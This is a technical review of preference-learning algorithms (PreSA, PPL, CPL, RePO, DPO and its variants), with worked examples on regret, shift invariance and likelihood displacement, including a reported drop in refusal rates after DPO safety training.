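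| Tasks | PreSA: reward | PreSA: cost | Learned models: reward | Learned models: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym, average of 10 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.50 |
| BulletGym, average of 4 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.71 |
| MetaDrive, average of 3 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.28 |

PreSA is safer in each group but earns less reward, especially in BulletGym. An average cost below 1 can also include unsafe policies, and PreSA exceeded the limit on three of the ten SafetyGym tasks. Raising $\delta$ from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the cost on a drone task from 2.21 to 0.72, while the reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54. The paper describes PreSA as robust to the temperature $\alpha$, but on a task with a rolling ball the cost was about 0.1 at three values of $\alpha$ and 2.8 at the fourth.

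Gong and colleagues also prove that performance on the safety labels generalises when the dataset is large enough, and conclude that a policy that is safe on the data will remain safe when deployed. The proof does not establish this conclusion, because it covers only new segments drawn from the same distribution as the recordings, and a trained policy may visit different states.

A test with human labels compared PreSA on two driving tasks with CPL trained on general preferences, for which raters weighed progress and safety together. PreSA drove safely in 85% of runs on average and CPL in 77%. With ten runs for each of three seeds, the difference is two or three runs out of thirty per task, which chance could easily produce.

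## Regret that depends on who produced the segment

CPL scores a segment by the optimal advantages of its actions, so two identical segments get the same score whoever produced them. Cho and colleagues argue that regret should also depend on the producer. Their method, Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL), gives each segment a *policy label*, which records the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ that produced it. The score of a step is its negative regret,

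$$-\text{Reg}(s,a) = Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following the behaviour policy. The optimal advantage has $Q^*$ in place of $Q^{\pi_b}$, so it assumes that the best policy takes over after every action.

### Contradictory labels

Cho and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. In data from a poor policy, $s_2$ leads to a score of 10 and looks better than $s_1$, but in data from the best policy, $s_1$ leads to a score of 20 and looks better. State $s_1$ might be a precise grip on the drawer handle, from which only a skilled arm can open the drawer.

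With policy labels, the two answers are compatible, because the grip is the better position but the poor policy fails to use it. Without labels, an algorithm that attributes all the data to the best policy can only treat the same state's mix of wins and losses as chance in the environment. Cho and colleagues call this *likelihood mismatch*. If two thirds of the comparisons come from the poor policy, the best-fitting prediction is that $s_2$ wins two thirds of the time, so the learned policy moves towards the worse state.

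The contradiction arises only if raters take into account what the producer does next. A rater who judged by optimal advantage would give the same answer for both policies. Knox and colleagues' delivery study used optimal values, so it provides no evidence that people judge the way PPL assumes. A person watching a short clip also seldom knows how the agent would have continued.

### Rewards that share a best policy

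PPL uses the same maximum-entropy setting as CPL, where $A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$. Writing $\beta(s)$ for the optimal value of a state gives

$$Q^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s) + \beta(s).$$

The reward is what remains after subtracting the discounted value of the next state:

$$r(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s) + \beta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\beta(s')].$$

Cho and colleagues prove that every choice of the function $\beta$ gives a reward with the same best policy $\pi^*$, and that no other rewards have it. The $\beta$ terms are potential shaping with $\Phi = -\beta$. One appendix leaves out the $\beta(s')$ term, which makes $\beta$ a bonus for being in certain states and can change the best policy. The class of rewards that share $\pi^*$ is narrower than the set of rewards with the same best actions. For example, doubling every reward preserves the best actions but makes the maximum-entropy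 policy less varied, so the policy stays the same only if $\alpha$ doubles too.

As with the optimal advantage, this shaping drops out of PPL's regret, because changing $\beta(s)$ changes $V^*(s)$ and $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ by the same amount.

### Regret as a function of the policy

To train a policy directly, PPL has to express $Q^{\pi_b}$ without a reward. Cho and colleagues do this with a fixed-point argument, but there is a shorter derivation. For every action, $V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$, so the equation also holds on average over the behaviour policy's actions. The behaviour policy's own value is the average of $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi_b(a|s)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

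$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_b}(s) = \alpha\,D_{KL}\big(\pi_b(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[Q^*(s,a) - Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)\big].$$

The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_b/\pi^*)$ over the behaviour policy's actions. The last term is the same kind of gap one step later, multiplied by $\gamma$, because both policies get the same immediate reward for the same action. Repeating the substitution at every later step gives the paper's main theorem:

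$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\sum_{l>0}\gamma^l D_{KL}\big(\pi_b(\cdot|s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s_l)\big)\Big] = \alpha\bar D(\pi_b\|\pi^*; s,a).$$

The sum runs over the states that the behaviour policy would visit after the action. Negative regret is therefore

$$-\text{Reg}(s,a) = \alpha\big[\log\pi^*(a|s) - \bar D(\pi_b\|\pi^*; s,a)\big].$$

The log-probability is CPL's score. The second term is zero if the best policy produced the segment, and otherwise it lowers the score.

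In the earlier example with $\alpha = 1$, grasping the handle is worth 1, missing it is worth 0, and the best policy grasps with probability 0.73. The table gives the theorem's results for four possible producers.

| What the producer does at the handle | KL divergence from the best policy | Value of being at the handle |
|---|---|---|
| Grasps with probability 0.73 | 0 | 1.313 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.120 | 1.193 |
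| Always grasps | 0.313 | 1.000 |
| Always misses | 1.313 | 0 |

The two numbers in each row of the table add up to 1.313, the optimal value. Suppose a clip ends just as the gripper arrives at the handle and $\gamma = 0.9$. Its last step scores 1.18 lower if the producer always misses than if it is the best policy, although the clips look identical. Because of the entropy bonus, an arm that always grasps has more regret at this temperature than one that tosses a coin. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the order reverses, and the shortfall is almost 0 for the arm that always grasps and 0.43 for the one that tosses a coin.

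PPL adds these regrets over the steps of a segment. The regret at each step also includes later mistakes, so the sum counts a late mistake many times, whereas the regret that Knox and colleagues proposed counts each mistake once.

### What the contrastive KL term penalises

Putting the learned policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$ turns the score into a training objective. Besides CPL's log-probabilities, the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected segments now contains

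$$-\bar D(\pi_b^+\|\pi) + \bar D(\pi_b^-\|\pi)$$

for each step, up to the factor $\alpha$. Cho and colleagues call this *contrastive KL regularisation*. It penalises the learned policy for departing from what the preferred segment's producer would do later on, and rewards it for departing from what the rejected segment's producer would do.

The down-weighting factor λ applies only to recorded actions, while the KL term also covers actions that the producer might have taken but didn't. Suppose the preferred producer grasps the handle 70% of the time and repositions the gripper otherwise, and the clip shows a grasp. CPL's score is highest if the policy always grasps, but the KL term for this producer is best if the policy grasps 70% of the time.

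However, the KL term doesn't prevent the drift that λ was meant to stop. The following calculation is not from the paper. Suppose both producers pass through the same state, and the learned policy multiplies the probability of every action that either of them takes by 0.2 and moves the remaining probability to an action that neither takes. Both divergences rise by $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, and the two rises cancel. λ also multiplies the rejected segment's divergence, so with λ = 0.5 half of the rise remains as a penalty. In states that only the rejected producer visits, the KL term rewards moving away from that producer's policy without limit. PPL therefore still needs λ in the offline setting, where Cho and colleagues set it to 0.5.

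The KL term also makes the learned policy depend on the quality of the data. Cho and colleagues show that maximising negative regret on preferred segments, with an entropy bonus, amounts to matching the future behaviour of the policies that produced those segments. If the best policy produced all the preferred segments, PPL converges to it. Otherwise, they say, going beyond the dataset requires new behaviour and new comparisons.

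### Looking ahead L steps

Computing $\bar D$ exactly would mean running the behaviour policy forward from every recorded step. PPL instead treats the rest of the recorded segment as a single run of that policy, looks $L$ steps ahead without discounting, and averages:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[-\log\frac{\pi_b^+(a^+_{t+l}|s^+_{t+l})}{\pi(a^+_{t+l}|s^+_{t+l})} + \log\frac{\pi_b^-(a^-_{t+l}|s^-_{t+l})}{\pi(a^-_{t+l}|s^-_{t+l})}\right].$$

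At $L = 0$ nothing remains of this term, and PPL is CPL.

The approximation changes the method more than the paper acknowledges. Each recorded action's log-probability under the learned policy appears once in CPL's score and again, with weight $1/L$, in the look-ahead of each of the previous $L$ steps. The first action in a segment therefore has a total weight of 1, and the weight rises evenly to 2 over the next $L$ steps and stays there. The behaviour policies' probabilities don't depend on the learned policy, so they only add a fixed offset to each comparison. Practical PPL is thus CPL with most steps counted twice, plus an offset that makes some comparisons matter more than others.

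The offset is also a weak indicator of how good a producer was, because it depends on how typical the recorded actions were of the policy that took them. It averages roughly zero for two equally random policies, even if one succeeds far more often than the other. It helps distinguish good policies from poor ones mainly when the poor ones are also more random.

### Results with one and two behaviour policies

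Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the same six MetaWorld tasks that Hejna and colleagues had used. The one-policy datasets contained runs from policies with about 50% success, and the two-policy datasets mixed such runs with runs from policies with 20% success. A simulated rater again compared 64-step segments, with dense or sparse labels. The paper reports peak success rates averaged over four seeds, and the table averages these results over the six tasks.

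| Data | PPL | P-IQL | Imitating preferred segments | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, dense | 68.2% | 62.7% | 58.4% | 50.9% |
| One policy, sparse | 71.7% | 68.7% | 55.4% | 51.1% |
| Two policies, dense | 57.5% | 52.3% | 42.7% | 34.1% |
| Two policies, sparse | 66.2% | 57.8% | 44.0% | 40.4% |

PPL has the best average on all four datasets and uses about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL, the reward-based baseline. Much of its lead comes from the Bin Picking task. With dense labels from one policy, PPL succeeded in 83.5% of Bin Picking attempts, compared with 62.0% for P-IQL and 22.7% for CPL. Without this task, PPL's average lead over P-IQL shrinks to between 0.7 and 4.5 points.

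PPL also beat P-IQL on every dataset for Button Press and Drawer Open. P-IQL won on every dataset for Door Open, and on three of the four datasets for both Plate Slide and Sweep Into. P-IQL's ten wins in 24 comparisons contradict the paper's claim that PPL consistently outperforms the other methods. On Door Open, PPL had the highest return but a rather low success rate, which Cho and colleagues attribute to a badly designed reward function in the benchmark.

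### Why CPL did so badly

CPL did worse than imitating the preferred segments in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. In the paper that introduced CPL, it beat such imitation by at least 15 points when learning from the simulator's state. Before testing on the new data, Cho and colleagues reproduced CPL's results by running its official code on Hejna and colleagues' original data. They also trained PPL on the same data.

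| Original CPL data | CPL, as first reported | CPL, run again | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 66.6% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| Sparse | 67.9% | 61.9% | 63.1% |

The rerun roughly matches the published results, except on Plate Slide, where CPL scored about 15 points lower. A faulty implementation is therefore unlikely to explain CPL's low scores on the new data. PPL leads CPL by only about one point in the rerun, but by 17 points on the new one-policy data with dense labels.

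The number of behaviour policies can't explain that difference, since one level of policy produced the data in both cases. Adding the 20% policies widens PPL's lead over CPL only from 17 to 23 points with dense labels and from 21 to 26 with sparse ones. Most of that lead must come from something else about the new data.

Cho and colleagues describe two changes from the setup of Hejna and colleagues, who cut off runs after a success signal so that successful steps wouldn't dominate the segments. The new datasets keep those steps, and their labels may be noisier because Cho and colleagues didn't retrain the oracle's value estimates on the recorded runs. All methods received the same labels, but some may tolerate noise better. A third possible difference is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The settings table lists it at 0.25 for the CPL reproduction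 and at 0 elsewhere. The experiments don't separate these causes, so they show that CPL can fail badly on data prepared in another way, but not that missing policy labels made it fail.

Cho and colleagues simulated the rater with Hejna and colleagues' labelling procedure, which scores a segment by its rewards and the oracle's values at its two ends, regardless of who produced it. The labels therefore follow CPL's model of the rater more closely than PPL's, so the experiment can't show that PPL's account of human judgement is right.

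### Guessed labels

Segments in offline recordings are not usually labelled with the policy that produced them. For such data, Cho and colleagues assume that each segment came from a deterministic policy that always takes the recorded actions. The term for the behaviour policy then drops out of the loss, leaving only the learned policy's log-probabilities.

Guessed labels reduced performance only slightly on data from one policy, but substantially on data from two. Cho and colleagues conclude that true labels become more important as the data become more diverse. The comparison between guessed and true labels is better evidence for policy labels than the comparison with CPL.

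By the calculation above, PPL with guessed labels differs from CPL only in counting most steps double, which is nearly the same as doubling CPL's temperature $\alpha$. Guessed labels did almost as well as true ones on one-policy data, so most of PPL's lead there probably comes from this reweighting. Running CPL with twice the temperature would test this.

### Online training without λ

An agent that collects its own data already knows which policy produced each segment. Cho and colleagues trained PPL from scratch on such data in five MetaWorld tasks, without behaviour cloning or down-weighting (λ = 1). They argued that new comparisons would correct out-of-distribution actions. Each comparison paired a segment from the newest policy with one from a policy chosen at random from the last 25. The algorithm sampled three times as many segments from the newest policy as it needed and kept those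 with the highest regret scores.

PPL reached success rates comparable to those of PEBBLE, a 2021 method that learns a reward model and explores without rewards before training. PPL used 8.8% as many parameters. The result fits the view that λ matters mainly offline, but there was no matching run at λ = 0.5 to show whether down-weighting would have helped or hurt. Cho and colleagues also found online training quite sensitive to how the algorithm chose the comparisons.

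### The same regret for language models

Two of the researchers behind PPL later carried the idea over to text with new colleagues. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, treat the prompt and the text so far as the state and the next piece of text as the action. Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The theorem about $Q^* - Q^{\pi_b}$ keeps its form, and negative regret becomes

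$$\alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} - \bar D(\pi_b\|\pi^*; s,a)\right].$$

As in PPL, $\beta$ cancels, but the justification is different. Adding a word to a text has only one possible result, so nobody can mistake a poor policy for chance in the environment. Kim and colleagues accept this and instead make a psychological argument that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with alternatives, and that regret captures both habits. Their experiments don't test this claim on people.

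In the preference experiments, four Qwen models answered 16,000 prompts, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers in place of human raters. Kim and colleagues then trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to prefer the top-scoring answer over another chosen at random. They compared RePO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose score is the log-ratio to the reference model without the KL term, and with KTO, which learns from separate labels for good and bad answers. The maths experiments used about 63,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, all from one model.

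| Model and test | RePO | RePO, guessed labels | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 36.6 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 23.9 |
| 1.7B, Arena-Hard | 27.1 | 26.6 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| 4B, Arena-Hard | 60.1 | 59.9 | 63.9 | 44.5 |
| 1.7B, GSM8K (school maths) | 80.5 | 80.7 | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| 4B, MATH (competition maths) | 65.5 | 65.7 | 67.4 | 56.7 |

RePO beats DPO in every row, but KTO beats RePO in three of the five. The maths comparison is biased towards RePO because Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for RePO, which ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. Guessed labels do about as well as true ones in maths, where there was only one producer to label.

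RePO divides its look-ahead by the number of remaining tokens (pieces of text), so the end of an answer gets extra weight. By the same kind of calculation as for PPL, the last token of a 300-token solution counts about seven times as much as the first. The end of a maths solution usually contains the final answer, so this weighting alone may explain part of the gain.

Kim and colleagues offer another explanation, that scoring by regret inherently favours finished solutions. Their lemma states that regret at an accepted final answer is never higher than the average regret at an earlier point, as long as the producer is at least as close to the best policy as to the reference model. The proof has a sign error, and the lemma can fail. Suppose the best policy produced the solution and the reference model gave the last token a probability of 1. Regret at the final answer is then 0, but the average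 regret is negative at any earlier point where the two models differ.

The supporting experiment removed the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added the shortened versions as rejected answers. For the 1.7B model, DPO's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's stayed near 80%. But the paper's main results list DPO at 77.3% without the added answers. From that baseline, DPO gained only 0.4 points, which would be little evidence that it had lacked something RePO already had.

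## The same invariance in language-model training

Language models also learn from comparisons, in which a rater chooses between two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) how to train the model on these choices without a reward model. Their method, DPO, uses the one-step case of the log-probability scores for robots. The prompt $x$ is the state, the whole answer $y$ is a single action, and the score is the log-ratio of the model's probability of $y$ given $x$ to that of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model before this training.

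### How the prompt's term cancels

DPO starts from the usual goal of fine-tuning with a reward, which is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference model. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then divides by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

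$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one, the loss is

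$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

The cancellation is harmless for the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. A model's answer doesn't affect which prompt it receives, so a bonus that depends only on the prompt doesn't change which answer is best.

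The loss can still leave the policy undetermined. Suppose it has fixed the ratio $R$ between the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer. If these two have a combined probability of $m$, the preferred answer has probability $mR/(1+R)$. When no other answers exist, $m$ is 1 and the ratio determines both probabilities. When others exist, $m$ can take any value up to 1 without changing the loss. Comparisons among all the possible answers would fix $m$, but a dataset typically contains only two answers per prompt. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this problem likelihood underdetermination.

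### An example with three answers

The following example is an independent calculation. A model can answer a question with "No", "Never" or "Yes", and the rater prefers "No" to "Never". Suppose training can change only one hidden number, which roughly measures agreement. Raising it by $\delta$ multiplies the probability of "Yes" by $e^{\delta}$, that of "No" by $e^{-\delta}$ and that of "Never" by $e^{-2\delta}$, before rescaling. The log-ratio of new to old probability is then exactly $\delta$ higher for "No" than for "Never", so training raises $\delta$. The table uses $\beta = 1$.

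| Change $\delta$ | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.90 | 0.127 |

The loss falls steadily while the model learns to give the opposite of the preferred answer. For very small changes, the probability of "No" rises slightly, reaching 0.604 at $\delta = 0.1$, and then falls. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the same pattern in real training, where the preferred answer's probability rose slowly and then fell.

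Shift invariance allows this outcome but doesn't cause it. If each answer had its own adjustable parameter, a training step would raise the parameter for "No", lower the one for "Never" and leave the one for "Yes" unchanged, so "No" would always become more likely. Here "No" becomes less likely because all three answers depend on the same hidden number, and the quickest way to separate "No" from "Never" is to move that number towards "Yes".

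### What the reference model prevents

The reference model enters the loss as one fixed number for each pair, the log of the ratio between the probabilities it gives the two answers. This number sets the starting point, so every pair begins with a loss of 0.693. If raters disagree about a pair, it also determines where training should stop. When 82% prefer the first answer, the loss is lowest when the odds between the two answers are about 4.6 times the reference odds at $\beta = 1$, and more than three million times at $\beta = 0.1$. If each pair has only one label, there is no stopping point at any $\beta$.

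Like an unseen action in CPL, an answer that is in none of the comparisons doesn't appear in DPO's loss, and neither does its reference probability. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three answers in which DPO can minimise its loss by giving them probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, although the reference model never gives the third answer. Reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty, such as PPO, rules this out because the penalty would be infinite. DPO's derivation assumes the same penalty, but the penalty constrains the result only if the comparisons cover the answers that the policy might move to. In practice the policy stays near the reference model partly because it starts there and takes small steps.

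The reference model can also weaken training on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* describes pairs for which the reference model favours the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.4. Once the policy has moved from these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, the gradient weight on this pair has dropped by nearly half at $\beta = 1$, but the policy still gives the rejected answer more often.

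### Likelihood displacement in trained models

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define *likelihood displacement* as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss also falls. Several groups, including Pal and colleagues in *Smaug* (2024), had already observed it and attributed it to limited model capacity, long answers or the interplay of many training examples. Razin and colleagues showed that it can occur without any of these. They trained three models with DPO, using a single prompt per run. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were one token long. The table gives the largest drops during training, averaged over ten prompts.

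| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

Razin and colleagues call the displacement *benign* when probability moves from "Yes" to a token such as "yes", and *catastrophic* when it moves to a much worse answer. Catastrophic displacement happened mostly when the preferred and rejected tokens were similar in meaning.

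Their explanation extends the example above to many dimensions. A model stores a list of numbers for each token, its *unembedding*, and the token's probability depends on how closely this list aligns with the model's hidden state. Training moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. If the two unembeddings are similar, their shared part cancels, and the remaining direction may align better with an unrelated or opposite token than with the preferred one.

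For longer answers, the similarity of the hidden states matters as well. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states over each answer's tokens, giving $H^+$ and $H^-$, and define the *CHES score* as

$$H^+\cdot H^- - \lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. To test this, models were trained on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, chosen at five levels of the score. The results followed the predicted order exactly. The preferred answers' log-probability rose at low scores and fell further as the score increased. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement, although Pal and colleagues had suggested it as the cause.

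The most worrying result is that safety training with DPO made models refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues had each of two models write two answers to each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, labelled refusals as better, and trained the model on these pairs. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the models were mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores avoided the drop.

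### Later evidence and disputed causes

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm the effect but disagree about its source. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both answers became less likely on test prompts as well as on the training pairs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that both answers became less likely in Pythia-410M, a small model trained on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, while probability shifted to answers the model was already confident in. Other researchers call this shift the squeezing effect.

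One reason for squeezing is that the two answers soon diverge. After the first token that differs, the rejected answer's remaining tokens follow a prefix that never occurs in the preferred answer. Training then lowers the probability of each rejected token without a preferred token to raise in its place, and most of the freed probability goes to whichever other token was already most likely. The distance score had the same problem in states that only the rejected segment visits.

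*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses. A few tokens can have this effect because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If one token in a 200-token answer becomes a thousand times less likely and the probabilities of the other 199 stay the same, the whole answer becomes a thousand times less likely.

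*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts a different argument, that DPO must make preferred answers less likely because the average log-ratio between the trained and reference models is a KL divergence, which has a fixed sign. The argument works if the reference model was first fitted as closely as possible to the preferred answers, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend when no fine-tuned model is available. Any departure from that fit lowers the preferred answers' average log-probability. If the reference model instead produced both answers, the average covers both. Moving their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the average log-probability, but the preferred answer still becomes more likely. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped the initial fitting, so that fitting can't be the only cause.

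Pairs of similar answers remain the best-supported cause of displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise links it to pairs whose preference signal is weak or ambiguous. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found, in a test on single examples, that one training step raised the probability of the preferred answer and of others close to it in meaning, but hardly affected an unrelated third answer. An answer's probability therefore also depends on comparisons of other, similar answers, and some of those comparisons may lower it.

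### When displacement is harmless or useful

A long answer is one of many ways to express the same content, so its exact wording can become less likely without harm if good paraphrases become more likely. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign there.

A fall in the probability of preferred answers can even be desirable, because a rater may prefer the better of two bad answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the preferred answer may be worse than what the model already produces. In that case, making it more likely makes the model worse. This fits Rafailov and colleagues' results on Anthropic's dialogue data, where DPO was the only computationally efficient method they tested whose answers GPT-4 rated above the dataset's preferred answers. A model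 that writes better answers than those in the data should not give the dataset's answers a high probability. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* also warns against treating the likelihood of preferred answers as a measure of quality.

The preferred answer's probability is therefore a poor warning sign on its own. Someone also has to check which answers gained probability, which is easy for refusals but hard for essays.

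### What each repair penalises

The next table applies several losses to the example with "No", "Never" and "Yes". The displaced policy comes from the last row of that example. The good policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.85, 0.06 and 0.09, which keeps the ratio between "No" and "Never" the same as in the displaced policy. All extra terms have a weight of 1.

| Loss | Start | Displaced policy | Good policy |
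|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| DPO with a margin of 1 | 1.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Rejected log-ratio multiplied by 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.646 | 0.269 |
| DPO plus imitation of the preferred answer | 1.204 | 2.446 | 0.289 |
| DPO plus penalty below the reference probability | 0.693 | 1.935 | 0.127 |
| Each answer scored separately | 0 | −0.119 | −0.425 |

The **imitation** repair adds $-\log\pi(y^+|x)$ to the loss. This term penalises any fall in the preferred answer's probability, even when that probability moves harmlessly to a paraphrase. It prevented the drop in refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, though removing similar pairs raised refusals more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that the decline largely disappeared in length-normalised DPO with such a term, but did not test whether the decline would have occurred without the term.

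Pal and colleagues' variant, DPOP, adds a penalty only when the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference model, so it doesn't push the model to keep imitating an answer that has already become more likely. In the example, both this penalty and imitation make the displaced policy score worse than the starting model once their weight exceeds about 0.31. Neither distinguishes benign from catastrophic displacement.

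**Margins.** With a margin, the gap between the scores must be larger before the push fades, but their sum remains unconstrained. At $\delta = 2$, a margin of 1 more than doubles the push, so it can make displacement worse. IPO, another variant of DPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a target gap. With a target of 1, training in the example would stop at $\delta = 1$, when "No" has fallen to 0.41. This limits the fall without reversing it, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too.

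Length normalisation divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, which removes an advantage of long rejected answers. Suppose every token loses 0.1 in log-probability in a preferred answer of 50 tokens, and 0.05 in a rejected answer of 200 tokens. The totals fall by 5 and 10, so the DPO loss decreases. A normalised loss increases, because the preferred answer has fallen further per token. But lowering both per-token averages equally still leaves the normalised loss unchanged.

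**Unequal weights.** Multiplying the rejected term by a number below 1 penalises equal falls in both log-probabilities, as λ does for robots. In the table, this weighting clearly favours the good policy, but it still ranks the displaced policy above the starting model, because the log-probability of "Never" has fallen by more than twice as much as that of "No". Rafailov and colleagues had included a similar weight in a baseline that directly raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones.

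The APO-zero loss, $-\sigma(r^+) + \sigma(r^-)$, scores the two answers separately, where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scaled log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. It does not depend only on their difference, so it has no shift invariance. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) used it because the two answers in each pair differed by only a phrase or a single token. The loss rewards making the preferred answer more likely whatever happens to the other, which is undesirable if the preferred answer is poor.

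Another option is to change the logarithm. *AlphaPO* (2025) notes that raising a probability from 0.10 to 0.15 adds about 0.40 to its logarithm, but going from 0.60 to 0.65 adds only 0.08. The same difference in probability therefore gives a larger difference in score when both answers are unlikely. AlphaPO adjusts the shape of the score with a parameter. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for suitable scores by replacing the KL divergence in DPO's derivation.

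### Regularising scores and regularising parameters

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ask whether a low loss guarantees even that a model ranks two answers correctly. They show that it may not when models give nearly equal scores to some pair, such as two near-synonyms. If the largest possible gap between the two scores is 0.01, the lowest possible loss is 0.688. A model that scores both answers equally has a loss of 0.693, which is almost optimal, but it hasn't learned the ranking at all. No general guarantee can therefore bound the ranking error by the excess loss. This is a worst case, and confusing two near-synonyms may do little harm.

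Adding a margin provably restores a guarantee, with an extra error term if the model can't reach the margin. The SA-DPO method subtracts $\tau\Delta(y,y')$ from the scaled gap inside the logistic function, where $\Delta$ measures how different the two answers are. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, SA-DPO ranked 70% of the most ambiguous test pairs correctly, compared with 59% for DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, an automatic judge preferred SA-DPO's answers to DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons.

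One experiment fits their explanation badly. Mohri and Zhong say that SA-DPO relaxes the margin for near-synonyms, but on 100 such pairs it ended with a gap of about 6.3, compared with about 1.7 for plain DPO, which has no margin to relax. According to Razin and colleagues, separating similar answers causes displacement. Ranking accuracy wouldn't reveal this, since SA-DPO's loss depends only on the gap.

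The same invariance affects a proof that DPO ranks correctly on finite, consistent data. One step of the proof is that scaling up the model's logits, the numbers it turns into probabilities, makes the preferred answer's probability approach 1. That is true only if no third answer has a higher logit. With logits of 1, 0 and 2 for the preferred, rejected and third answers, multiplying them by 5 gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.007 and the third 0.993. The preferred answer still ranks above the rejected one, as stated in the theorem.

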